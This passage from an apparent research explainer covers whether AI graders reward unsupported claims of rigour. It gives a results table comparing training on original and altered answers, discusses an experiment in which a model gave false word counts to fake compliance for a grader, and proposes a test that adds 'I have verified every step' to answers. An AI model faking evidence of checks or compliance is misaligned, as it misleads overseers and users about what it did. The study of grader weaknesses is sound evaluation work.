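| None | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| 50 original answers | 8.86 | 8.51 |
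| 50 altered answers | 8.46 | 8.57 |
| 50 original answers and 1,000 general examples | 8.74 | 7.92 |
| 50 altered answers and 1,000 general examples | 8.79 | 7.99 |

Training on altered answers gave worse results than training on the originals in only one of four comparisons, GPT-4o's scores when the model trained on the 50 answers alone. In the other three, the model trained on altered answers scored slightly higher, although the paper concludes that altered answers consistently give worse results. The model learned by imitating the answers rather than by earning rewards, and the researchers measured its overall score, not whether it had learned to look rigorous.

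Two earlier results come closer. When Sun and colleagues rewarded naming fields, the wording changed more than the reasoning. In OpenAI's confession experiment, a model learned to fake evidence of compliance by giving false word counts because a grader rewarded it, though only on one task with a deliberately weak judge. It is reasonable to infer that models learn to look rigorous from ordinary graders in the same way, but none of these experiments demonstrates it.

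Before using a grader for training, a developer can measure how much it rewards unsupported claims of verification. The developer takes a sample of answers, adds a sentence such as "I have verified every step" to a copy of each, and has the grader score both versions. If the copies score higher, the grader is rewarding the claim without checking it.
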